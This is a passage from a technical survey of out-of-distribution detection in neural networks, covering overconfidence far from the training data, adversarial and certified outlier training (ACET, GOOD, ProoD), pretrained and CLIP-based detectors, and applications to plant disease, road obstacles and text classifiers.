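Suppose the detector accepts any input with an energy below 0, and the margin requires labelled dog images to have an energy of −5 or lower. If blur raises an image's energy by 3, from −5 to −2, the detector still accepts it. Without the margin, a labelled dog image could have an energy of −1, and the same blur would raise it to 2, so the detector would reject it.

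SCONE's margin helps only if altered images stay closer to the labelled images than images of new classes do. Its unlabelled training images aren't marked as altered examples of known classes, such as blurred dogs, or as new classes, such as wolves. In the full-spectrum test, an ordinary ImageNet network ranked altered images slightly below near-OOD ones, so training would have to reverse that order as well as move the boundary.

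### Why confidence grows far from the data

Hein and colleagues proved that, for nearly any unfamiliar input to a ReLU network, some change to the input will make the network confident if there is no limit on the size of the change.

A ReLU unit leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For inputs that activate the same units, the network is a linear function plus a constant. The network therefore divides the input space into finitely many regions, with one such function in each. The regions are convex, so the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

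The proof multiplies an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it outward along a straight line. The line cannot leave a region and come back, because the region is convex. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the logit of class $i$ is

$$f_i(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v_i^{\top}x+a_i$$

where $v_i$ and $a_i$ are fixed. The class with the largest $v_i^{\top}x$ pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to $\alpha$. Softmax depends on the exponentials of these leads, so its confidence approaches one. The only exceptions are rare directions in which two classes tie for first place, provided that no two classes have the same $v_i$.

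For three classes with slopes $v_i^{\top}x$ of 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and constants of zero, the confidence is 39% at $\alpha=1$, 84% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.995% at $\alpha=50$. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this rise to larger $\alpha$. LogitNorm has the same problem because it uses the ordinary logits after training.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to real images because pixel values have limits, but a network can still be overconfident about inputs within those limits. Hein and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network became 99.9% confident about random noise images once the images' pixel values were multiplied by a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the values back into the valid range, the network's confidence stayed above 95% for 99.9% of the images.

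A network with a different structure can avoid the theorem's conclusion. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, whose logits fade with distance from the training examples, give nearly uniform predictions far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a specially constructed extra class to a ReLU network. Far from the data, this class provably dominates the original ones, which an ordinary reject class is not guaranteed to do.

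### Training on worst-case outliers

A more practical threat is a small change to an unfamiliar image. Researchers usually design defences for attacks that change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. When $\epsilon$ is 0.01, each value can change by about two and a half of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image, which is hardly visible.

Hein and colleagues proposed Adversarial Confidence Enhanced Training (ACET), which searches this range for the version of each outlier that makes the network most confident, and trains on that version:

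$$-\log p_y(x)+\lambda\max_{\lVert u-x'\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_i\log p_i(u)$$

The first term is the usual loss on a labelled image $x$. The second is the classifier's highest log-confidence on any image $u$ within distance $\epsilon$ of the outlier $x'$. The exact maximum is too hard to find, so training approximates it. In the paper's experiments this took 40 search steps for every batch, so ACET needs far more computation than outlier exposure.

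They used blurred random noise and training images with shuffled pixels as outliers, with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The table shows the mean confidence, in percent, of CIFAR-10 networks. The middle column is for a network trained on the same kind of noise without the search.

| Images | Ordinary | Noise as outliers | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
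| Noise, altered to raise confidence | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |

ACET protected against altered noise, but training on unaltered noise gave almost no protection. Confidence on CIFAR-100 hardly changed with either kind of training, so robustness around noise seems to help little with unfamiliar objects. ACET's classification error was 8.4%, slightly below the ordinary network's 8.9%.

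ATOM, the outlier-mining method, runs a similar search on real images. Confidence in this kind of robustness depends on how well it was tested. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report that attacks adapted to the defence broke two published methods, and they list ACET and ATOM as only partly robust.

A cheaper version appeared in 2025. Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, generated about 10,000 outliers with a GAN trained on the familiar data. They altered each one in a single step that lowers its energy, so that it looks more familiar to the network, and trained toward a uniform target as usual. As a control, they added random noise to the outliers instead. These are AUROCs in percent over eight OOD datasets, with energy as the score:

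| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 93.8 | 84.4 |
| Outlier exposure with random noise | 96.6 | 91.1 |
| Adversarial outlier exposure | 96.8 | 93.7 |

Random noise accounts for nearly all of the gain on CIFAR-10 and about 70% of it on CIFAR-100. Two of the eight test sets are also random noise, which may have favoured both versions. Accuracy was slightly lower than with outlier exposure, at 94.4% rather than 94.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.8% rather than 75.5% on CIFAR-100.

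The robustness results are harder to judge because Botschen and colleagues tested only single-step changes, the kind used in training. As the permitted change grew, detection worsened much more slowly than with plain outlier exposure and never fell to the level of guessing. But a more thorough search might find images that fool the network, and the method does not guarantee that none exist.

### Certified limits on confidence

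A certificate is an upper limit on the network's confidence for every image within distance $\epsilon$ of a given one, so no attack within that distance can push the confidence above it. The limit is calculated directly instead of being estimated by searching for attacks.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, introduced a method of this kind called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with the range of values it could take and then works out the possible range of every unit, layer by layer. If a unit computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its output lies between 0.5 and 1.1. At the last layer, the method gets an upper limit $\Delta_{ij}$ on how far logit $i$ can exceed logit $j$. The confidence then satisfies

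$$\max_i p_i\le\max_i\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{-\Delta_{ij}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can be more than 1 above another anywhere in the range, the confidence can't exceed about 23%. GOOD trains the network to make the largest possible difference between logits small for outliers, and uses ordinary cross-entropy for the labelled images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and tested them on CIFAR-100 with $\epsilon=0.01$. In the table, "Attacked" is the AUROC after the strongest alterations they could find. "Guaranteed" is a lower limit on the AUROC under any alteration of that size. A guaranteed value of zero means only that the calculation could not rule out complete failure. All figures are percentages.

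| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD, all outliers | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

Outlier exposure performed best on unaltered images but was no more robust than ordinary training. ACET did best against the attacks, but a stronger attack could lower its 74.5% score. The guaranteed 54.2% is only just above chance, and the method that provides it scores 22 points lower than outlier exposure on unaltered images.

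That drawback comes partly from pictures of CIFAR-10 classes that remained among the outliers after filtering. The 80% version therefore applies the worst-case loss only to the outliers in each batch that are easiest to certify, and computes the loss on the unaltered images for the rest.

GOOD worked much better when the familiar data clearly differed from the outliers. At $\epsilon=0.03$, a house-number classifier had a guaranteed AUROC of between 97.3% and 99.8% on four kinds of unfamiliar image, and an accuracy of 96.3%. The training outliers included neither the CIFAR test images nor the noise used in this test, so the guarantees also held on datasets not used in training.

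When the classifier was trained on digits, GOOD had an AUROC of 99.0% on unaltered handwritten letters, compared with 92.7% for outlier exposure, even though GOOD had never trained on letters. Its guaranteed AUROC was only 3.3% when the letters could be altered by up to 0.3. That is a large change, and a letter may need few changes to become a digit.

Accuracy in these experiments barely changed, but all the networks had an architecture simple enough to certify. Interval bounds get looser with every layer because they ignore that units depend on the same pixels. Meinke and colleagues point out that this restricts GOOD to rather shallow networks, with a CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 91%. The ordinary ResNet-18 in OpenOOD v1.5 reached 95.1%. The certifiable network also uses more memory than a ResNet-50, and the method does not scale to ImageNet.

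ProoD, their own method, avoids this restriction by separating the two jobs. A small binary network estimates $r(x)$, the probability that an input is familiar, and any classifier can supply the class probabilities $q_i(x)$. The final prediction is

$$p_i(x)=r(x)\,q_i(x)+\frac{1-r(x)}{k}$$

This has the same form as the ideal prediction under outlier exposure. The classifier's confidence can't exceed one, so a limit on $r$ is enough to limit the final confidence:

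$$\max_i p_i(u)\le\frac1k+\Big(1-\frac1k\Big)\max_{\lVert u-x\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}r(u)$$

With ten classes, if $r$ stays below 0.2 throughout the range, the final confidence stays below 28%, whatever the classifier predicts. Only the binary network therefore needs certified training. After training it, Meinke and colleagues keep it fixed and train the classifier so that the combined prediction minimises the outlier exposure loss. The classifier is usually already unsure about an unaltered outlier, and if an alteration makes it confident, a low $r$ still keeps the final confidence low.

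The binary network tends to give low estimates of $r$ even for familiar images, which can hurt ordinary detection. Adding a constant to its logit raises all the estimates but weakens the guarantee. A constant of 3, for example, raises an upper limit of 0.2 on $r$ to 0.83, and the limit on confidence from 28% to 85%. Meinke and colleagues choose the constant by testing on the training outliers instead of learning it, because training would increase it until the guarantee disappeared.

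ProoD also addresses the theorem of Hein and colleagues. All the weights in the binary network's output layer are negative, and the ReLU units feeding it never output negative values. If their outputs grow as an input moves away from the data, $r$ falls toward zero and the final confidence approaches $1/k$. An earlier method, CCU, achieved a similar result with density estimates but gave no useful guarantee for images close to the familiar ones.

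Meinke and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy or ordinary detection performance compared with outlier exposure, so the main drawback is having to train and run a second network. The certificate covers only alterations to unfamiliar images, so it doesn't ensure that the detector accepts a slightly altered image of a dog. If the binary network classifies an unfamiliar image as familiar, the limit on confidence is too high to be useful.

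## Pretrained models, text and specialised fields

Most of the networks discussed so far learned from only one labelled dataset, sometimes supplemented with outliers. In practice, developers often take a network pretrained on a much larger dataset and fine-tune it on their own classes. Such a network already has features for many objects outside those classes. This should make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but it also makes it less clear which inputs count as unfamiliar.

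### What a pretrained network has already seen

Suppose a developer fine-tunes an ImageNet network to recognise diseases on apple leaves and then tests it with photographs of cars. The cars are OOD because they belong to none of the leaf classes, but the network has already learned to recognise cars from ImageNet, which has several classes of them. Rejecting the cars therefore doesn't show that the network would reject an object missing from both datasets. The problem is worse for models trained on images and captions from the web, because nobody can easily check what such a large collection contains.

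Pretraining helps anyone who just wants a working detector. The network that Li and colleagues trained on airplanes, cats and trucks could not tell dogs from cats because its training never required it to. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a network pretrained on it has learned the difference. But pretraining makes experiments harder to interpret, because a good result on common objects may come from the pretraining and may not extend to rare ones. Training the same pretrained network with and without outliers shows what the outliers add, but only for the inputs tested.

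### A few known outliers

In 2018, outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 network detect CIFAR-10 images. Fort and colleagues tested the same pair of datasets in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), using a pretrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After they fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, its features formed tight clusters, and a few known outliers improved detection significantly. They illustrate this with two familiar classes, buses and pickup trucks, and one unfamiliar class, automobiles. As the number of outliers grew, the detector's boundaries fitted the three groups better.

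However, the outliers and the unfamiliar test images in this illustration both came from CIFAR-10. The result applies to a developer who knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect and has a few examples, but it provides little evidence about other kinds.

One of the researchers also took the test, judging 940 to 1,700 images at a time, and reached AUROCs of about 96%, compared with 78.5% for an ordinary CIFAR-100 network.

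### Outliers described in words

Image-text models such as CLIP have one encoder for images and another for text. Training gives an image and its caption similar vectors, so the model can classify a photograph by comparing its vector with those of the class names. An outlier can therefore be a phrase instead of a picture. Park and colleagues explored this idea in 2023. *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (2024) applies text-only training to the detection of OOD and hateful images, and points out that text is easier to collect than images.

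The simplest version needs no training. Let $z$ be the image's vector, $t_c$ the vector of the name $c$, $N$ the set of familiar class names and $M$ a set of outlier names. A detector can score the image by the share of probability that goes to the familiar names:

$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_{c\in N}e^{\text{sim}(z,t_c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c\in N\cup M}e^{\text{sim}(z,t_c)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the familiar names are "bee" and "truck", the temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, and a photograph of a sunflower has a similarity of 0.22 to "bee" and 0.15 to "truck". With only these names, "bee" gets 99.9% of the probability. If the developer adds the outlier name "sunflower", with a similarity of 0.30, the share of the familiar names falls to 0.03%. The outlier names act as reject classes. An unfamiliar object whose name is not on the list, such as a scooter, gets a low score only if its image is more similar to some outlier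 name than to "truck".

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) starts from a large set of outlier class names. Many of these are uninformative, so the method condenses them into a small set of representative text vectors, generates some harder ones, and compares each test image with the resulting vectors.

A language model can also supply the outlier names, as in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024). The paper's list for ImageNet-1K includes sunflowers, rainbows, galaxies and many kinds of sunset. It also includes coral reefs, volcanic eruptions, green valleys and hot air balloons, although ImageNet-1K has classes for coral reefs, volcanoes, valleys and balloons. A detector that used these names could easily reject familiar photographs. Collections of outlier images can also contain familiar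 pictures, but a list of names is much easier to fix because a person can read through it.

Text can also replace outlier images in training. If a classifier takes CLIP's image vectors as its input, a developer can train it on the text vector for "waterfall" with the usual uniform-target loss. This works only to the extent that the word and a picture of a waterfall have similar vectors, which CLIP's training encourages but does not guarantee.

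### How the pretraining recipe affects detection

When a developer chooses a published network to start from, the most accurate one is not necessarily the best at detection. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested 56 ResNet-50 networks with 21 post-hoc detectors in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They used only networks trained on ImageNet, to keep the test classes out of the training data, and none was trained with a method designed for OOD detection. The eight test sets ranged from ImageNet categories that resemble the trained ones to handwritten digits and images that imitate sensor failures.

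Detection improved as accuracy rose to 76.19%, the accuracy of the standard recipe, and got slightly worse beyond it. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that point and −0.08 above it. Most of the networks below that point used adversarial training, which trains on deliberately altered images and usually lowers accuracy. The weakest of them had an accuracy of 55% and a mean AUROC of about 71%. The rise may therefore reflect the effects of adversarial training more than those of accuracy in general.

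Seven of the networks used contrastive training, followed by supervised training of the output layer. Their mean AUROCs ranged from 79.0% for supervised contrastive learning to 88.0% for SimCLRv2. An ordinary network, included as the zero-strength case of adversarial training, averaged 88.9%. Supervised contrastive learning produced the most accurate classifier of the seven, at 77.4%, but was the worst at detection, despite its good results on CIFAR-10. However, each average covers all 21 detectors, many of which suit ordinary networks, so a contrastive network might do considerably better with the right detector.

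The match between network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 10% for the network alone, 7% for the detector alone and 34% for the kind of OOD data. ReAct, for example, had an FPR95 of 16.8% on iNaturalist pictures with the standard network and 88.6% with torchvision's newer one. Performance fell less for scores based on distances between features.

Xiong traced the decline in torchvision's newer networks to two parts of the training recipe, label smoothing and Mixup. Label smoothing takes some of the target probability, typically 10%, from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. Both techniques lower the largest logit by a greater proportion for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, which can reverse their order. For example, if a familiar image's maximum logit falls 40%, from 10 to 6, and an unfamiliar image's falls 20%, from 8 to 6.4,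 the detector ranks them wrongly. Equal percentage reductions would have kept them in the right order. Label smoothing thus gives familiar images a weak version of the uniform target that outlier exposure uses only for outliers.

The newer recipe raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 80.9%, but lowered its AUROC with the maximum logit from 83.0% to 72.8%. AUROC fell only from 80.6% to 79.9% when the score was the distance to a near neighbour. Xiong then retrained just the output layer, without label smoothing or mixup. AUROC with the maximum logit recovered to 83.1%, and accuracy was still 80.3%. This repair takes little compute, and a tenth of the training images gave much of the gain. However, it can't restore the features, and AUROC with NNGuide, a score that uses both features and logits, recovered only from 65.8% to 77.5%, compared with 86.7% on the older network.

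Xiong also proposed a new training recipe, AugRevise, which treats blends of familiar images as artificial outliers. It drops label smoothing and adds a loss that fixes how far a blend should fall below an unblended image. If the larger share in the blend is $a$, the target is

$$\sum_i e^{f_i(\text{blend})}=a\sum_i e^{f_i(\text{image})}$$

The negative energy should thus be lower by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, for an even blend. The difference is only 0.11 for a blend of 90% and 10%. With softmax confidence on ImageNet-1K, AugRevise reached an AUROC of 84.8%, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD data, compared with 83.1% for LogitNorm. On CIFAR-100 the averages were 82.5% for AugRevise and 80.0% for LogitNorm, and on ImageNet-200 the two tied. AugRevise also used stronger image augmentation than the LogitNorm networks, so the new loss may not explain all of the improvement.

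All of these networks were trained on ImageNet or smaller datasets, so the results are about the training recipe, not the scale of pretraining. Krumpl and colleagues also tested four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. This suggests that a transformer's design alone isn't enough for good detection.

### Diseased apple leaves

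In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) tested outlier exposure and several alternatives on a practical task, classifying apple leaves as healthy or as having one of four diseases. The familiar data were 15,675 leaf photographs, and the classifier was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The auxiliary outliers were 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects outside ImageNet-1K's classes that ImageNet networks tend to misclassify with high confidence. The test data were cars, textures and flowers, with flowers as the near-OOD set. Accuracy is the average over the five classes, the other columns show AUROC, and all figures are percentages.

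| Method | Outliers | Accuracy | Cars | Textures | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, softmax confidence | None | 93.4 | 48.2 | 77.5 | 41.5 |
| Ordinary, energy | None | 93.4 | 51.6 | 77.7 | 40.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no outputs | None | 94.2 | 75.1 | 84.4 | 79.4 |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 93.6 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 82.6 |
| Energy loss | 1,600 | 92.3 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| WOODS | 1,600, mixed with leaves | 91.6 | 77.7 | 87.4 | 76.2 |
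| Reject class | 1,600 | 94.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

The ordinary classifier was no better than guessing on cars, even though ImageNet contains them. Pretraining on a class is evidently not enough if the output layer doesn't use what the network has learned. Shah found support for this on flowers, where the distance in feature space to the nearest leaf photographs gave an AUROC of 81%. Softmax confidence did much worse, at 58% according to the paper's text or 41.5% according to its table. Fine-tuning with the energy loss raised the distance score's AUROC to 98%, so it improved the features as well as the logits.

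The reject class did almost perfectly on data quite unlike its training outliers. Shah treats this as an approximate upper bound because the method has labelled OOD data. But outlier exposure and the energy loss used the same 1,600 images and also treated every one as an outlier, so the labels can't explain why the reject class did better. A likelier cause is that the reject-class network was trained again from the ImageNet weights, while the other two started from the finished leaf classifier and used a much lower learning rate. It also used separate yes-or-no outputs for the classes, which had improved detection even without outliers. The comparison doesn't show that a reject class is better than a uniform target, but it does show how well rejection can transfer in a narrow task with a pretrained network.

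Outlier exposure made the network uncertain about the leaves too when the learning rate was too high and the outliers had too much weight. Training with outliers from the start, which had worked best in 2018, did not converge reliably with only about 10,000 images. WOODS has penalties that grow whenever the network exceeds set limits on false rejections or classification loss. In early runs, one of these penalties grew out of control and validation accuracy fell by 20%. Shah fixed this by capping the penalty and loosening the limit on false rejections.

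### Unfamiliar objects on the road

A classifier gives some output for every image, but an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and names them, can miss an unfamiliar object because its training treats anything without a label as background. If the detector draws no box around a sheep on the road, a score computed for each box can't flag the sheep.

Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, therefore taught detectors to find unfamiliar objects as well as to label them. They made the training outliers in four steps:

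1. ChatGPT listed 90 kinds of object that would be unusual in a street scene.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, painted these objects into street photographs, either in place of familiar objects or on free stretches of road.
3. Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects from a text description, checked the results. If the generator had repainted the original car instead of a penguin, the researchers restored the photograph. If it had painted nothing recognisable, they discarded the box.
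4. They fine-tuned a pretrained detector on the photographs, with one additional class for all the painted objects.

This gave 10,702 photographs with 15,604 painted outliers and 82,197 familiar objects. The method trains a reject class on synthetic outliers instead of using the uniform-target loss. The results are given as average precision (AP), which combines precision and recall and requires the boxes to fit closely. In the table, every box drawn by the detector trained without outliers counts as an unfamiliar object.

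| Training | RoadObstacle | RoadAnomaly | LostAndFound | Familiar objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 11.3 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 42.2 |
| VOS | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 42.0 |
| Painted outliers | 47.6 | 25.2 | 29.8 | 40.6 |

The test objects were real, so training on painted objects carried over to photographs. VOS found only 2.9% of the objects in RoadObstacle, compared with 85.2% for the new method. Its virtual outliers train the detector to classify boxes but not to place them. The earlier tests of VOS on MS-COCO and OpenImages used AUROC, which does not count objects that the detector misses.

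Transfer was uneven, with much lower AP on RoadAnomaly than on RoadObstacle. RoadObstacle shows small objects on the road from the front of a car, much like the objects painted onto free road. RoadAnomaly uses pictures from the web, with other viewpoints and crowded groups of animals.

Since 20 of the 90 kinds of outlier also appear in the test sets, Ilyas and colleagues retrained the detectors without them. On LostAndFound, this lowered a vision-only detector's AP from 32.0% to 30.5%, while removing 20 other kinds instead lowered it to 31.5%. For Grounding DINO, removing the overlapping kinds lowered AP from 29.2% to 25.6%, and removing the others lowered it slightly more, to 25.1%. Evidently the detectors did not depend much on training with the kinds of outlier they were tested on. But they may still have seen these objects in pretraining. The vision-only detector was pretrained on COCO,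 which has a class for sheep, so it would have seen the kind of animal that appears in RoadAnomaly even with sheep removed from the outliers.

Fine-tuning also improved Grounding DINO, which can already look for unfamiliar objects from a text prompt. A version also trained on a second set of street scenes reached 39.2% AP on Fishyscapes, another road test, compared with 22.7% for the best earlier method, which relied on prompts alone. Naming the new class "anomaly" instead of "OOD" raised AP on RoadAnomaly from 21.4% to 26.9%, probably because the text encoder already had a useful meaning for the word, but lowered AP on LostAndFound from 27.4% to 25.7%.

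A quarter of the painted photographs provided most of the benefit. They raised the vision-only detector's AP on RoadObstacle from 12.0% to 46.4%, and the full set raised it to 48.7%. AP on familiar objects fell from 40.4% to 40.0% with a quarter of the photographs and to 38.7% with all of them. Checking the outliers carefully also helped. In 1,307 cases the generator had replaced a car with another car instead of an outlier, and restoring these raised AP on cars from 51.0% to 54.7%.

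### Unfamiliar questions and unknown answers

Text classifiers also receive unfamiliar inputs. A bank's chat system might use an intent classifier to sort messages into a fixed list of requests, such as checking a balance or blocking a card. A request for a recipe fits none of them, so it is OOD, just as a house number is for a CIFAR-10 network. Outlier exposure applies without any change, as it did in the 2018 experiments on newsgroup posts and film reviews. A vague message about a card, by contrast, is a familiar kind of input that could match more than one request on the list.

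Krumpl and colleagues measured how much image detectors confuse these two situations. They compared softmax confidence with GRAM, which uses activation statistics from several layers. The figures are mean AUROC in percent.

| Task | Softmax confidence | GRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified from misclassified familiar images | 84.8 | 50.0 |
| Correctly classified familiar from OOD images | 90.7 | 89.7 |
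| Misclassified familiar from OOD images | 67.7 | 89.7 |

GRAM detects unfamiliar images well but does not indicate whether the network has classified a familiar one correctly. Softmax confidence does both to some extent.

The difference between an unfamiliar question and one the model can't answer matters even more for a language model trained to decline some questions. A question about an obscure person's birthday is ordinary, even if the model doesn't know the answer, and a model may be able to answer a puzzle in a format it has never seen. Training it on examples of questions to decline resembles outlier exposure with a reject class, and raises the same doubt about transfer. A model that learns to decline questions about obscure people might have learned to recognise gaps in its knowledge, or only to recognise questions about people. Testing it on new questions of the same type can't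 show which. A better test would use questions of a different type, such as chemistry questions, and include some that the model can answer, to check that it doesn't decline everything new.
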